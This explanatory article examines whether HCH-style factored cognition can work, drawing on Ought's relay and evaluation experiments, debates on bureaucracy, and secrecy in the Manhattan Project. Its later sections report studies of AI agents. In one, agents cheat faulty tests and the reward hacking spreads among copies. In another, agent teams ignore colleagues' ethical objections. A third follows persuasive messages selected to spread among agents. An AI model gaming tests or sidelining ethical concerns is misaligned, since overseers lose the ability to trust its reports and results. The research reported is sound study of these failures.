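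### The step nobody can divide

In *Intuition*, Harth argues that it is a mistake to treat Ramanujan's flashes as a special kind of thought. People also catch balls and recall that 8 × 5 is 40 without seeing how their brains do it. They use the word "intuition" only when a result seems to need an explanation and they can't give one. On this view, most steps in all thinking are hidden, and Ramanujan differed in how much his brain could do in one hidden step.

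Harth calls these single steps cognitive primitives. One example is a chess master's ability to judge a position at a glance, which usually develops after seeing thousands of positions. HCH can't divide a primitive into smaller steps, and its workers don't live long enough to acquire many new ones. Every worker also needs primitives, because after getting the answers to their subquestions, they still have to see for themselves what those answers imply. Developers can start with an expert who already has many primitives, but the tree can't add many more.

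Harth also argues that ordinary thought is a form of factored cognition. When asked for 12 × 17, many people find that an easier problem comes to mind, 10 × 17, then another, 2 × 17, and then the sum. Someone choosing a present for a friend wonders what the friend enjoys, then what the friend has complained about lately. So HCH and a person who thinks for a century both divide problems, but the person can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer improves the next question.

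In Harth's simple model, each answer increases the thinker's progress by a fraction *c*, so after *t* questions progress has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. If a worker with an hour asks 20 questions and each answer adds 20 per cent, the worker's progress grows about 38-fold. A long-lived thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question overtakes the worker after about 18,000 questions, and after 50,000 the thinker's progress has grown about 22,000-fold. The figures are invented, and the model assumes every worker starts from nothing, although good notes might pass on some of the progress. The worker could also ask the tree which question to ask next, but Harth expects that finding the perfect question is about as hard as solving the problem.

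Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent, and was 85 per cent confident that Ought would never show people who didn't know a subject, and had at most 30 minutes each, doing something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. Another participant in the discussion also didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks, but pointed out that Ought had long been considering much larger trees, with machine learning to automate some of the work.

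## What did Ought's experiments with short-lived human workers find?

From 2018 to 2020, Ought ran experiments in which people played the short-lived thinkers of HCH. Each person worked for a few minutes, or saw only a few hundred characters, and then somebody else took over. Workers solved few of the problems in the early experiments. In the later ones they judged answers somewhat better than chance, but not reliably. Ought could rarely tell whether the poor results came from the division of labour, the choice of task or the workers' inexperience, and readers still disagree about what the results mean.

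### Ten minutes a turn

The best-known experiment grew out of a game suggested by Buck Shlegeris, who had written the 2018 paper on amplification with Christiano and Amodei. In the game, a team solves a programming problem by email. Each player has ten minutes to make some progress and write an email to the next player. Shlegeris wanted to know how much slower this would be than one person working alone, and how the slowdown would depend on turn length. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns seemed much easier than ten-minute ones.

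His example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The cube of 345 is 41,063,625, and rearranging its digits gives two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes. Testing every arrangement of every cube would be slow, and a faster method is to write each cube's digits in ascending order. All three cubes above then become 01234566, so a program only has to find the first string that five cubes share. This shortcut is a small conceptual insight that somebody has to think of, though one line of notes would then be enough to pass it on.

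Shlegeris gave himself a 75 per cent chance of solving the puzzle in five hours. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, which meant over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. Shah's rough model implied that a relay would never solve the puzzle unless one player could solve it alone in under ten minutes. He didn't fully trust the model, because it left out clever strategies that players might develop, but he expected those to take a long time. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible. Even then, the fifth player might ignore the first four, see the answer and leave later players to write the code.

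Ought ran its version, called Relay, from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber built the software and led the project. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and each had ten minutes. The first player started with only the problem, and the relay ended when a player computed an answer that the Project Euler site accepted. Ought chose problems that required some mathematics as well as code and would take one of its players between 20 and 90 minutes alone. For example, a simple puzzle from the site asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291, so a sensible program builds up the count from the counts for smaller numbers instead of listing every sum.

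In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

The success rate was one in ten, but most problems didn't get much time. The 48 hours of work came to 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received 72 minutes. One person working alone, with no notes to read, might have needed that long. Fifteen of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they received 50 minutes at most. Ought also noted that not all of the volunteers could have solved these problems on their own.

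Some chains made cumulative progress. On the puzzle Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and had the right answer after three turns. On Empty Chairs, seven people improved a mathematical solution but didn't finish it. The answer to A Scoop of Blancmange was still wrong by one part in a hundred million after 13 turns, so Ought counted that puzzle as unsolved.

### A bug that outlived 41 players

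The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656. The players had to count the step numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program recorded which of the ten digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly marked a number's first digit as not having appeared. The mistake stayed in the code until the last turn, and Ought thinks it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

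Seven hours is more than four times Ought's longest estimate for one person, so a shortage of labour doesn't explain this case. To find the bug, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. The site could reject a wrong answer immediately, but it didn't show which line was at fault. A person working alone also introduces bugs, but knows which parts of the code they wrote carelessly. Ought observed that players who didn't know each other found it hard to be confident that nobody had introduced a bug earlier.

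A small test would probably have exposed the error. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets both conditions, and a program that omitted the opening 9 would have found none. Any player could have written that test in one line and passed it on. The strategies Ought found helpful included tests for parts of a problem, lists of next steps, and time set aside to prepare the next player's turn.

### What helped the players

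One participant later compared the experience to returning to one's own project after a long break, with poor notes. On some problems, the participant could follow the work so far and add to it. On others, the participant found a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading to catch up took the whole ten minutes.

The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, well-defined job. One puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. But someone first had to understand the whole puzzle to work out that it needed such a test.

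Players also invented ways to cut down reading. They marked their notes with square brackets and struck out dead ends so that newcomers could see what to skip. When the notes on one puzzle got messy, several players spent their turns tidying them and writing out next steps. In at least one document, players proposed that some people should only organise the notes. Goldhaber came to think that a player who splits off a piece of work should first decide exactly what result it will give the person who needs it.

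According to Ought, people usually needed several attempts to learn to improve the next player's position instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Most of the 103 volunteers played only a few times, so Ought began running Relay with small teams, but the main results come from people who had hardly practised.

### Splitting questions in Mosaic

A relay player could look at the whole problem and all earlier work if there was time to read it. Ought's other web app, Mosaic, was closer to HCH. Each question had its own workspace, where a worker could either answer it or write subquestions for other workers. The worker couldn't see the rest of the tree of questions. In the set-up Ought described in December 2018, every workspace had a time budget, which the worker could use or pass on to subquestions. An automatic scheduler assigned the work because a human manager had found assigning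 it harder than expected.

Ought held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with seven to ten participants. They came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, so many of them would have known what the experiment was for. In all but one session, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

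A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, roughly twelve times as long. If several people were working during those hours, the difference in total labour was even larger. The groups finished only a few questions before their hour ran out. Ought was confident that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and added that the sessions had probably not reached its hardest part.

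The sessions led Ought to replace the time limit with a tighter limit on how much people read. Having only ninety seconds made everyone frantic, which may have made the problems harder than they needed to be. Limiting each workspace to, say, 400 characters in and out would still force people to divide the work. However, experiments with this limit reveal more about thinkers who see very little information than about short-lived ones.

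The trees of subquestions also grew too large to finish. Ought therefore added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, to answer the subquestions that seemed easy to break down further. The other workers could then spend their time on the parts where division might fail. This saved labour, but a success would depend partly on the oracles, and on the judgment that the subquestions they answered were easy to break down.

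### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, in which workers produced answers, to factored evaluation, in which they compared answers. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a worker might say whether "dog" or "cat" was a better answer.

Ought gave several reasons for switching to factored evaluation. If experts or AI models can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers from tiny pieces wastes effort. It is often easier to evaluate an answer than to find one, as with a completed Sudoku. Interesting tasks also needed enormous trees of subquestions. Oracles could keep these manageable, but if opponents then chose which branches to expand in search of places where the division fails, the set-up would already be close to factored evaluation. Evaluation also helps with training. A model can try to copy an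 example of a good answer, but when it can't copy it exactly, the example doesn't show which imperfect answer is better. Developers can use a judge's verdict as a reward because it does show this.

The change made sense for supervising AI, but the experiments no longer tested whether short-lived workers could come up with ideas. Somebody who had read everything now supplied the answers, and the workers only chose between them. A success would have supported Christiano's hope that many limited people can check what a better-informed system proposes.

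The first evaluation experiments used album reviews from the music magazine *Pitchfork*. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters, too few for a whole review. Two experts who had read the text each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The experts could argue as they liked but couldn't lie about quotations or where they appeared in the text. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing.

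Each question produced two more answers, one honest and one malicious, and a new judge chose between them. That judge could ask questions too, so the tree could keep growing until judges decided without asking any. If every judge used all six questions for three levels below the top, the tree would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. One real tree ran for more than two months without reaching an answer at the top. It contained 42 subquestions, and 22 people completed 195 assignments on it. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, and each conceded the rest to the other. With three levels below the top, this reduces the number of judges from 259 to four.

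By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the useful tactics they found suited only this game and this kind of text. Ought's staff also had trouble finding good strategies. Neither of two proposed strategies was enough alone. In one, the judge would always ask the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the answers, and then follow it. In the other, each expert would set out a complete argument in a standard form before anyone checked it.

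Ought concluded that a few people needed to do concentrated work on strategies for dividing questions, "not intermittent time here and there". Finding such strategies was an open-ended research problem, and the organisation most committed to dividing such problems decided to give this one to people who could stay with it. That was a practical decision and not an experimental result, but it fits the critics' view of where long attention matters.

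### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought simplified the task for its next study, published in January 2020. Experts now built the whole argument in advance, and judges only had to check its steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert was at least 90 per cent confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim from smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine the case.

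Ought tested three depths of argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim with several subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. No judge saw the review. Ought also tried to keep anyone from judging several steps of the same argument, but had too few participants to prevent this entirely.

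The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough to be valid. This rule is strict, and a true claim is more likely to fail it the longer its argument is. As an invented example, if judges wrongly rejected one good step in ten, a true claim with four steps would pass about 66 per cent of the time, and one with twenty steps about 12 per cent.

At least four people judged each step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates. It ranked the estimates, took the one at a certain percentile and compared it with a threshold. Ought had enough judgments to analyse every step of 49 arguments, using 2,722 judgments in all. After seeing the data, it chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

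| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1: claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2: subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The figures for the first two depths include two further arguments, for a total of 51. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on only 20 of 51 claims. Their score of 0.55 therefore gives some idea of how much fitting the settings afterwards can inflate a score.

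Adding quotations seems to have helped, because results at depths 1 and 2 were better than chance in a range of settings. The comparison between those depths matters most for HCH, since only depth 2 divides an argument among several judges. The difference was small, with 33 correct verdicts out of 51 against 34 out of 49, and Ought acknowledged that the results don't establish any difference. Some judges at depth 2 had also been allowed more text.

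Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims. The best setting for depth 2 took nearly the lowest estimate for each step, so one very doubtful judge could get an argument rejected. Other settings did worse, with accuracy between 0.55 and 0.67 across three that Ought gave as examples. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

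The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one false claim, the film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks across the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but the opposing expert had only 200 characters to quote. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. Given only the quotation *q*, a claim *S* looks more than 60 per cent likely, but given the whole text *t* as well, it is less than 10 per cent likely:

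P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A similar difficulty arose with true claims. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film experimental without calling it experimental, and no short quotation conveys the combined effect of those paragraphs. This illustrates, on a small scale, the objection that some knowledge is hard to pass on in pieces. With a larger tree, though, workers might have handled this case by discussing what each scene contributes.

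Judges also struggled to notice missing evidence. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statements were spreading. The subclaims established only that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad people were seeing it despite a ban in China. The reviewer had in fact been pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could see the gap but could answer only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. A rebuttal in the expert's own words might have fixed this, so the experiment's rules were partly responsible for the failure. Ought traced other errors to experts who had built their arguments badly or chosen ambiguous claims.

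### Two accounts of the relay

Relay became the most widely discussed of these experiments after John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described it in 2022 in a deliberately one-sided attack on dividing up problems. He was retelling a participant's account, in which players had about five minutes each (he wasn't sure of the number). According to this account, the shared document was mostly useless, and people repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that people had "utterly failed" to divide the problems, as he thought anyone with experience of real companies would expect.

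He wrote that this basically matched Ought's account, but the two accounts differ in important ways. Turns lasted ten minutes. Ought's write-up doesn't mention a lone solver, and it says the Prize Strings players built on earlier work to reach the answer. The participant may still have been right about other problems. Only four relays succeeded, so one strong player could account for most of the successes. Shah had predicted that something like this might happen.

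If it did happen, it would be evidence about individual talent as well as about dividing the work. A player who can solve in ten minutes a problem that takes others an hour doesn't need the relay. The earlier turns would have served mainly to find that player. That could be useful in a group of strangers, but not in a tree of identical copies, because no copy is more talented than the rest.

The write-up's main conclusion, much more cautious than Wentworth's, is that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on Project Euler problems. The conclusion is tentative because nobody made a rigorous comparison. Goldhaber later said that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question. The groups had found the problems difficult, but the cause might have been the problems, the mix of people or the software. Wentworth based his stronger conclusion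 mainly on what he had seen in companies, which is a separate argument about how organisations work.

Shah had predicted the poor results but drew a more hopeful lesson from them than Wentworth did, and he suggested two changes that were easy to test. He thought, without great confidence, that players could have done significantly better if they had designed a protocol in advance and all agreed to follow it. He also said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

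### Conditions that Ought did not test

Ought didn't report a trial of a trained team that used one fixed protocol for months, though it did try practice in a looser sense. *Progress Update October 2019* (2019) reports that more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week, three times as much as in the whole of Relay. But these people were evaluating answers, and Ought often changed the set-up from week to week to try to improve it. Nobody systematically varied the length of a turn either, although that was one of the questions Shlegeris had started with.

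None of the tasks required a concept that was new to the world. The SAT questions and reviews tested reading, and experts already knew the answers. The Project Euler puzzles came closer, because players had to find a mathematical shortcut for themselves, but they knew that a solution existed. A good programmer could find it in about an hour, whereas the critics' claim is about breakthroughs that take one person months or years.

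The relay's results can't simply be scaled up to HCH, because the relay was easier in one way and harder in another. It was easier because its puzzles were short relative to its turns. A puzzle that takes one person 20 to 90 minutes lasts two to nine ten-minute turns, which for workers who live one day would be equivalent to a problem that takes only two to nine days. The relay was harder because anyone can read far more in a day than in ten minutes, and explaining a difficult idea may take an hour however simple the project is.

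The experiments count against the most optimistic view, that people given a tree or a shared document will quickly find good ways to divide an ordinary intellectual task. Most participants in Relay, Mosaic and the *Pitchfork* games didn't. A sceptic can fairly ask why division should work on problems that take months when it took so much effort on problems that take minutes. But a failure in an exploratory experiment is weaker evidence than a success would have been. If strangers with ten minutes each had solved hard puzzles efficiently, that would have been difficult to explain away, whereas their failure has several ordinary explanations.

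Ought later found the results hard to interpret. In its *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, staff recalled that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing how to divide it. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real uses.

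By then the organisation had turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to search and summarise scientific papers. Elicit keeps the idea of dividing work into steps that people can inspect. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, the system can break the question into whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention placebos, and what each of those paragraphs states. In *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller also describes ICE, a tool that chains language-model calls together, and work on dividing up the question of how strong a trial's evidence is. Researchers already have checklists for judging trials, so the models could start from a division that people had worked out long before.

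## Would copies that share one goal avoid the failures of human organisations?

Ought could rarely tell why its teams had struggled, but Wentworth thought it was for the same reason bureaucracies do. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail as ordinary ones do. Defenders of HCH reply that Hugh's copies all share one goal, while office workers also have careers and rivals to think about. How much a shared goal helps depends on why human organisations fail.

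### Failures without bad intent

In Wentworth's experience, most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help. His essay *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* gives examples of coordination failures in which nobody was being selfish. The marketing department of a car dealership advertises particular cars, but the sales staff don't know which ones because the two groups rarely talk. When the US invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios. An army officer who needed to reach the marines on the other side of the island had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg in the United States.

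The essay also cites pay as evidence that coordination is scarce. Entrepreneurs, managers and investment bankers spend much of their time coordinating other people, and they tend to earn more when they have more people to coordinate. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as one reader pointed out, such work may also pay well because it is risky or depends on contacts, money and legal privileges that few people have.

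Wentworth thinks good ways to divide a problem are scarce too. People can follow a division worked out long ago, as on an assembly line, but they are bad at finding new ones. They also find it hard to judge work in a subject they don't know. Wentworth expects a business owner who knows what she wants from a deal and a lawyer who knows contract law to write a worse contract together than an owner who knows both. More workers won't solve this, because if the person at the top can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake, she can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either.

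A defender of HCH suggested that the person at the top could forward the question undivided to a community of copies, who would form teams, try different approaches and criticise one another. Wentworth replied that in software companies, a boss can explain the entire problem and the staff still solve the wrong one. The written question is already an imperfect substitute for what the boss has in mind.

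Another reader objected that companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed, but added that a hundred people can match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, while HCH has to succeed without anyone doing a large part of it. He also agreed that some problems divide well. His test is whether aligning AI includes even one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial.

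This is a demanding test. As an invented example, suppose a project has 50 essential subproblems and people have an independent 98 per cent chance of dividing each one successfully. They would divide all 50 only about 36 per cent of the time. But a subproblem that nobody can divide stops the project only if it is also too big for one worker and there is no way around it.

### What differing interests explain

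Wei Dai is also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from human institutions. People in an institution have different interests, even when they consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so an institution can't add coordinators freely. Dai pointed out that in economic theory, most inefficiency depends on differing interests. A monopolist, for example, sets a high price to increase profit and so loses sales that would have benefited both sides. If everyone in the model wanted the same thing, most of this waste would disappear. It would also be hard to explain why large firms exist, since independent contractors could trade with one another instead.

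Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same research. He thinks the main difficulty is working out whose contribution led to a good or bad result, and that people often don't know this even when nobody is hiding it. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Even though they trusted one another to report honestly, pricing risk saved a great deal of negotiation.

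The housemates were short of time, which HCH wouldn't be. Dai replied that detailed, laborious work may not be a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that if extra coordinators were so useful, institutions would already spend much more on them, although he admitted that managers might avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. His best evidence comes from working at start-ups of about 20 people, who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that shared goals aren't enough to prevent such problems when labour is limited.

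### One protocol, many copies

Shah, who had predicted the relay's poor results, gave three reasons why HCH might do better than a human bureaucracy. One is that typical employees don't share their organisation's goals. Wentworth saw no reason why imitations of people would be different. People tend to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and copies would do the same. Shah was imagining a model trained only to do its task, without other human desires, and he acknowledged that producing one may be the hard part. He thought even copies with human desires would have less office politics, because they would be identical.

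His second reason is that developers only have to work out a protocol once. If learning an elaborate way of working takes 100 hours, a company with 1,000 employees needs 100,000 hours of training, but developers can train one model for 100 hours and copy it 1,000 times. Wentworth accepted this point. He added that if HCH depends on it, proposals should make it more central, and testing it on people should be a high priority.

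The third reason is that a hundred rounds of amplification would imitate about 10³⁰ thinkers, who might use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any scheme by supposing that the trend reverses at some enormous size. Shah agreed that size is a reason for hope only if a somewhat larger team already does better than a smaller one.

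Shah and Wentworth also compared how they imagined teams of their own copies, and they agreed about small teams but disagreed mainly about large ones. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do far better than one, if they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do much better than he does alone, but that they would refuse to run a bureaucracy and wouldn't use many copies. He also distrusted this picture, because most people probably believe an organisation of their own copies would work well, and he thinks most of them are wrong.

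Tests of programming agents provide some evidence about the effect of team size, though only for very small teams. *CooperBench* (2026) found that pairs of agents working on the same software did worse than one agent given both jobs. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. These results support Wentworth's view, but they don't show what agents could do with a well-designed protocol.

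### Ten people who all understand the project

Byrnes, who worked on many engineering teams, has an objection that applies whatever people's motives are. He agrees that ten people can design a better product than any one of them could alone, but in his experience, all ten have to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding of the project overlaps heavily. He would work on the algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and pin down what users needed, although he wasn't the best on the team at any of these. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and somebody had to know about both to see it. He is sure that the project would collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

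The total labour would be the same, but more of it would go into learning the project. If that took everyone four days, ten people with 50 days each would have 460 days left in total, and 100 people with five days each would have only 100. Each person in the larger group would also have to explain things to many more colleagues.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each task had two requirements that affected the same code. For instance, one might be to ignore capitalisation when sorting a list, and the other to add an option to sort it in reverse. One program can do both, but two programmers who each rewrite the same line will produce conflicting versions.

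| Arrangement | Success on clashing requirements | Cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent knows both requirements | 62% | 1.0 |
| Two agents work at once, each knowing one | 16% | 1.2 |
| Two agents work at once, both knowing both, and can exchange messages | 56% | 2.7 |
| Two agents take turns, each knowing one | 54% | 1.2 |
| One agent knows both and delegates each to a helper | 58% | 1.6 |

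The first three rows support Byrnes. Sharing the requirements recovered most of the lost performance, but at well over twice the cost of a single agent. Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference. The last two rows are more encouraging for HCH. Taking turns worked well because the second agent could see the first one's code. Delegation also worked well, and it is closer to HCH, where a parent knows the question before splitting it. However, six other combinations of model and software averaged only 46 per cent with delegation, against 60 per cent for one agent. These tasks were also small enough for one agent to understand completely, unlike Byrnes's projects.

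### Messages that survive because they persuade

Wentworth's other main worry is about which messages reach the top of the tree. Suppose a worker far down ignores the question and answers that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by a stirring argument. If the argument persuades the worker above, that worker passes it on. An enormous tree will produce many such messages even if they are rare, and workers at each level will choose among them. Even if no worker means any harm, the message that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of a vast number, whether or not it is true.

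Copies would also be poor at filtering out false arguments, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A false argument that persuades half of all people would persuade all of ten independent judges about once in 1,000 attempts, but if the judges were copies of one person and always agreed, it would persuade them all half the time. Real copies would see the argument in different contexts, so the true figure should lie in between.

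Shah agreed that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but knew of no good evidence that it alone would make teams useless. Another participant thought HCH was especially vulnerable because it rarely tests its conclusions against the world. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments.

Teams of AI agents do filter messages to some extent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Opus 4.1 different roles in an imaginary consultancy or software company. Across 12 tasks, the teams met business goals better than a single agent on average, but followed ethical guidelines less well. In the consultancy, agents working on narrow jobs ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them, so objections were less likely to affect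 the final proposal. Using a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly eliminated the ethical gap in the consultancy and in one of the two software tasks, but didn't shrink it in the other. The teams' business results count against the view that dividing work always makes a group less capable.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied selection more directly. The researchers repeatedly chose and revised messages that spread well among agents, then followed the messages through chains of brief meetings. The agents kept their files but forgot each conversation. Some messages survived many meetings, though their content often drifted as agents restated them. Some models resisted, and a short warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. Because the researchers deliberately selected the messages, the experiment doesn't show that HCH would produce such messages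 by itself. The warning's success supports Shah's point about protocols, since developers could give it to every copy at once.

### How cheating spreads among copies

Agents can also influence one another without trying to persuade anyone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of them copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty and expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that deliberately gave the wrong answer.

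When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Among those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

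This evidence concerns cheating rather than ideas. The agents could easily see that the cheat was useful, because no honest program could pass every test, whereas the value of a new concept may take a long time to see. Still, the results show that identical agents with the same written rules don't necessarily keep one another honest. In HCH's basic tree, workers can't see what workers on other branches have written, so behaviour could spread this way mainly in versions with a shared memory.

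The results also depended on which model was used and what messages the agents sent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds when honest agents sent warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

A short life may also offer some protection. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

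## Did secrecy between departments slow the Manhattan Project?

Copies of Hugh would all want the same thing, but a copy given a small piece of work might not know what it was for. The Manhattan Project deliberately put many of its workers in that position. Secrecy clearly held up some of the work, though nobody can say by how much it delayed the bomb. The case tests one of the limits on HCH's workers, ignorance of the goal and the context. It is poor evidence about short lives, because the project's workers stayed for months or years and had time to learn their jobs.

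### Only what the job required

General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the project in September 1942. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria 2025). *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin 2000) traces this system, called compartmentalization, to Gregory Breit, a physicist who had coordinated some of the research before Groves arrived. People higher up knew more, but almost nobody outside the director's office could see the whole project.

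Groves thought the rule was essential for security. He also thought it made people more efficient, because they had to "stick to their knitting" and couldn't use the project to satisfy their curiosity. He had a point, since most builders and machine operators could do their jobs without knowing how a bomb worked. Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. Knowing more could also distract people. The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to lead the calculations for one bomb design, but he was so taken with the idea of a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, that the head of his division replaced him in July 1944.

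Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained in late 1942 that secrecy was damaging the work. He and Edward Teller were old friends, and orders to withhold information from each other spoiled even their conversations about unrestricted subjects. Szilard said this led to technical misunderstandings. Any figure for the time lost would be a guess, because we can't observe how the project would have gone without the restrictions.

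In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his wartime work, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an example of an outsider helping a group. His boss at Princeton sent him to Chicago to visit each group and learn its problem well enough to start work on it. At one stop, Feynman suggested a different method, and within half an hour his host had solved a problem that had occupied the group for three months. One story can't show how often groups were stuck in this way. It is a point in favour of short-lived thinkers, though, because the idea came from a brief visitor, albeit one with years of training in physics.

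Distance between groups caused trouble too. In the summer of 1942, the physicist John Manley travelled between laboratories at eight institutions to coordinate their research. David Hawkins, who wrote the official history, thought even the early calculations suffered badly because the researchers weren't in one place (reprinted in Los Alamos Science, 1983). Manley and his colleagues recommended bringing the work together, and the Army built a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

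### The colloquium inside the fence

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, wanted his staff to talk freely. Groves accepted this up to a point because the site was isolated. Information could come in from the rest of the project but could not leave without Groves's approval.

In May 1943, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, proposed a regular colloquium where staff would hear about each other's work. Oppenheimer reviewed the entire programme at the first meeting, which alarmed Groves. They compromised by admitting only people with a science degree, which excluded most civilian technicians and most soldiers doing technical work. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as an exception for the top scientists, while everyone else had to keep to their own jobs.

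Participants disagreed about what the colloquium achieved. The physicist Victor Weisskopf thought each scientist had to know the whole project to be creative. Hawkins and Groves thought the meetings mattered more for morale and a sense of common purpose than for the information. This disagreement matters for HCH because AI workers might do without the meetings if the benefit was mainly morale, but hiding the whole picture from them would be a serious handicap if people needed it to have ideas. Thorpe and Shapin collected many recollections in favour of open discussion, but the laboratory never ran for long without it, so we can't compare how it worked with and without open discussion.

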